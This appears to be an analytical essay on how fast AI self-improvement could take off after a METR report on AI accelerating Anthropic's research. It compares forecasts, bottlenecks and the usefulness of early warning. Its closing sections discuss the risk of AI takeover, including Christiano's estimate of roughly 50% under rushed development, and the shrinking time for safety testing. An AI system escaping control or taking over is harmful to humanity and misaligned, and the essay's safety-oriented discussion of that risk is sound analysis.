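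If Yudkowsky's "mediocre" and "great" self-improvement correspond to multipliers of two and ten, his figure of a month to get from one to the other implies that AI's contribution doubles every nine or ten days, and his figure of an hour implies that it doubles every 19 minutes. Nobody can train a large model in 19 minutes, so the one-hour figure makes sense only for an AI that can rewrite itself without retraining.

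Davidson's 2023 forecast is harder to convert because he measured the share of tasks AI could readily do. He guessed that AI would be speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 by the time it could do 20% of the economy's cognitive work, so his takeoff begins a little before the 2x mark. His best guess was that AI able to do all of that work would need 10,000 times as much effective computing power as AI able to do 20%. He thought effective computing power would probably grow at least fivefold a year, and possibly a hundredfold, which gives a takeoff of between two and nearly six years. He put even odds on three years or less. For the move from 20% to 100% of AI research, he gave only a 30% chance of under three years, because he expected AI to reach 20% of AI research before it reached 20% of the economy's cognitive work.

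Davidson also thought that progress without sudden breaks could still be very fast, and put about a 15% chance on such a takeoff lasting less than a year. One of his reasons was that human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. If a similar difference separates AI that can do a fifth of the work from AI that can do all of it, developers might need only about ten times the training compute. One reason to expect a slower takeoff is that computers often use their speed or memory to do part of a job, with methods that never extend to the rest. Davidson's numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because in 2023 he considered it unlikely that anyone would develop AI able to do all cognitive work by 2030.

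Forethought estimated in 2025 that once AI has fully automated AI research, there is a roughly 60% chance that the resulting software explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten. These estimates don't cover how long it takes to reach full automation. But they imply that a sustained tenfold pace is unlikely even after automation, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming the multiplier will easily pass ten.

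The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has moved furthest and fastest. Its best-known scenario, which *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes, had AI passing human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028. The group's own estimates later drifted to later dates and then came back:

- In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with such a system would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
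- In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. With this system, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- In November, after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all put the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 as the likely outcome, provided nobody deliberately slows down much. They calculate that AI's present effect on the pace of progress is five months ahead of the 2027 scenario.

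A superhuman AI researcher would presumably speed up AI research tenfold, though it isn't defined that way. If it did, the group expects most of the climb to take between a couple of months and 14 months. Eli Lifland's median had been around 2030, so evidence from a single week moved it by about three years.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, subtracted one from AI's speed-up of coding, estimated how fast the result doubles, and extrapolated. Subtracting one leaves AI's contribution relative to people's, so the same method works for the progress multiplier. METR's tentative figures put that multiplier at about 1.7 in October 2026, which makes AI's contribution 0.7. If the contribution was 0.1 a year earlier, it has been doubling every 4.3 months and would reach nine (a multiplier of ten) after another 16 months. If it was 0.2, it has been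 doubling every 6.6 months and would take about two years. Nobody measured the contribution in 2025, and the difference between 0.1 and 0.2 would have been almost impossible to detect at the time.

### Cotra's year

The day after METR's report came out, Cotra argued that a naive extrapolation from it gives superintelligence within a year. She starts by estimating how much faster researchers must now be working. She assumes software is improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, researchers must be working four to nine times as fast, which is the square of the software speedup. A faster pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to about ten times.

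She compares this to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. That would help more than having ten times the staff, because ten people get in one another's way. She expects the effect to compound, as better AI speeds up the researchers further and they produce better AI sooner.

How soon the doublings in research pace finish depends on how much progress each one requires. Suppose a laboratory now works at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles with every 1.4 years' worth of progress at the old rate. The doublings then follow Christiano's 2021 schedule and finish within a year. If each doubling requires two years' worth of progress instead, they finish in 17 months.

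Even on the one-year schedule, most of the progress comes near the end. When the multiplier reaches ten, with about ten weeks left, the laboratory has made 3.2 years' worth of progress at the old pace. If superintelligence requires ten years' worth, the curve reaches it in the last three days, when the multiplier is around 300. The one-year forecast therefore depends heavily on the least believable part of the curve. If bottlenecks held the multiplier at ten, ten years' worth of progress would take just under 18 months, which is still soon enough to be alarming.

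The compounding is the weakest part of the argument. Cotra herself points out that AI's help has to keep growing just to sustain the faster pace, because each improvement takes more work than the last. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that software efficiency and research effort had both been tripling yearly. On those figures, a laboratory that doubles its pace of software progress must increase its research effort ninefold every year to maintain that pace. More staff and chips supply a threefold rise, so AI has to supply the other threefold rise. If labour counts for half of research effort, the labour multiplier must grow ninefold a year just to maintain the doubled pace.

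The labour multiplier may be growing about fast enough to sustain the doubled pace. In Anthropic's informal staff polls, the latest answer was about 12 times, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. If "a few" means four, the multiplier is growing eightfold a year, and the doubled pace would hold roughly steady rather than compound. If it means three, the multiplier is growing 16-fold a year, and the pace would rise. The polls are too weak to show which is right.

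Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain and says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also quotes her calling for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". She herself describes the forecast as "naive", so repeating it without that qualifier overstates her claim.

Cotra, Christiano and the AI Futures Project are also not three separate confirmations, because they all changed their views largely in response to the same METR report. Anthropic redacted most of that report's key evidence. Cotra works at METR, and her post thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project for comments.

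### Reasons to expect slower progress

Davidson discussed the main bottlenecks in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. Economists had often told him that something other than thinking would hold research back. In the extreme version of this view, no amount of AI labour could speed up research more than two- or threefold. Davidson said nobody could refute that from history, because hardly any field has had a sudden, large increase in cognitive labour while its other inputs stayed the same. If the extreme view is right, Anthropic may already be most of the way to the limit, and the multiplier will never reach ten.

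He considered the need for large experiments the strongest objection, since AI researchers who think a hundred times faster still have to wait weeks for results. Retraining time worried him less. If AI researchers made software 10,000 times more efficient, a laboratory could train a model for three months to get the full benefit, or for one month and still get a 3,333-fold benefit. Laboratories can also improve a finished model through better tools, prompts and fine-tuning (further training that uses a small fraction of the original computing power).

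METR saw no significant bottlenecks ahead, which is the best available answer to Davidson's economists. But as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR examined the right ones. METR could also look for constraints only at the present pace, and a supply of compute that is enough for experiments at twice the old pace may run short at five times.

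Agents' performance on real work is another reason for doubt. Naam argues that the gap between what forecasts imply and what agents do at OpenAI and Google is widening every month. His data cover agents working alone, so they are more relevant to the climb from a twofold to a tenfold pace than to METR's finding. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold pace requires AI to take over at least 90% of the work, including work that agents now do badly.

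Extrapolating Anthropic's automation figures suggests the opposite. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's estimate that Claude would lead most internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly nearly automate it by the end of that year. But the figures rest on Claude's own ratings, and the last tasks to be automated may be much harder than the earlier ones. Naam's evidence is better because it comes from real outcomes, though OpenAI's agents are improving too.

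In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under half. He thinks some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a serious possibility. He also says that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a great deal, and the arithmetic above supports this. Most of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down, but people can still decide to do so.

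### Progress in bursts

All the curves so far are smooth, but a commenter on the 2021 transcript gave three reasons why takeoff might still be fast. First, the commenter accepted that AI progress looks smooth over many years and thousands of tasks, but argued that each task tends to improve in sharp jumps. Designing better AI may be a relatively narrow task, and so more prone to jumps than the economy as a whole. Second, only the last step, from nearly human to clearly superhuman, may matter for humanity's future. Chimpanzees, for example, are close to us on the scale of animal intelligence but have no economic effect. Third, AI may be far from making full use of existing hardware, which would leave room for a sudden gain. The commenter thought any two of the three would be enough for a fast takeoff with little warning.

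Suppose AI's contribution grows eightfold every year. If the growth is steady, doubling every four months, the multiplier takes 13 months to climb from two to ten. If it all comes from one new model a year, the multiplier can go from two to nine when that model arrives. In the second case, researchers would see almost no acceleration for months, and some people would probably conclude that progress had stalled.

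The jump at Claude Mythos Preview gives this worry some support. But AI that can finish tasks seven times as long doesn't necessarily contribute seven times as much to research, because people still have to choose the tasks and check the results.

Two things should make the jumps smaller. Anthropic's three unreleased models came only a month or two apart, so its researchers don't have to wait a year for new tools. AI research also covers a wider range of tasks than the comment assumes, so jumps on different tasks should average out until full automation is close. The chimpanzee comparison has held up worst of the three, if METR is right about how much AI assistants already help.

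### What the warning is worth

Christiano expects people to see the acceleration before it becomes overwhelming, and they have now seen some of it. A large share of forecasters changed their minds within a week of METR's report, so in that sense the warning worked.

It also came late, about a year after Anthropic's pace had begun to rise. Kokotajlo, one of the people most worried about rapid progress, had given such an acceleration only about a 4% chance, according to Mowshowitz. If AI's contribution doubles every four months at first and feedback then speeds up the growth, the climb from two to ten takes about eight months, and another 11-week assessment like METR's would take nearly a third of that time. Laboratories could shorten the delay by measuring continuously. In 2023, the summary of Davidson's talk, *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, recommended that they watch for early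 signs of AI speeding up AI progress. Anthropic has since promised six METR staff "employee-like" access, Mother Jones reports, though such access still depends on company policy.

Yudkowsky's doubt was always more about what people would do with a warning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace in September. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Yet Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #195* that by about two weeks after METR's report, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had new models out, and Anthropic was selling shares to the public. In early December, Mowshowitz's *AI #197* described a second essay by Amodei, with a five-part proposal for legislation, and a measure of progress that OpenAI had offered to help pace the field. Neither slows the acceleration now, though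 both may help people control it later.

A month is too short to judge legislatures by, but the contrast with OpenAI's pauses earlier in the year is striking. Companies seem to respond more readily to an incident than to data showing faster progress, which is bad news for anyone relying on such data to prompt action.

Christiano has become much less comfortable. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He says his most obvious past mistake was expecting slower progress, and he doubts that present risk assessment and governance would detect problems in time to respond. This is consistent with his claim about precursors, because progress can be smooth and still too fast for institutions to keep up.

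More time also helps only if people can use it to make the systems safe. In his lectures that month, Christiano (2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*) called the existing fixes promising but partial. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Yudkowsky would probably call that optimistic, but the two now disagree much less about whether a few months of warning would be enough.

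One hope is that AI will speed up safety research too. In an interview recorded in October 2025, which Wiblin summarizes, Cotra argued for redirecting AI labour towards the problems that AI creates. This redirection is essential because an equal speed-up doesn't help. If both kinds of research run ten times as fast, safety researchers still have the same amount of work to do before each new level of capability, and slow human decisions take up more of the available time. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, makes a similar point that each faster generation leaves less time to test the model before it helps build the next one. A month of checks spans what used to be two months of progress if research runs twice as fast, and ten months if it runs ten times as fast.

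The same arithmetic favours acting early. If a government takes three months to agree on a pause, laboratories make about six months' worth of progress if AI has doubled the speed of research, and two and a half years' worth if AI has made it ten times faster. Christiano adds that a laboratory that pauses after building a very powerful model may have it stolen, and the thieves would have no reason to wait. He therefore wants developers to slow down now, while they improve security and learn how to stop. On this view, months of measurable acceleration can be useful, but only to people who have agreed beforehand what measurement would make them act.
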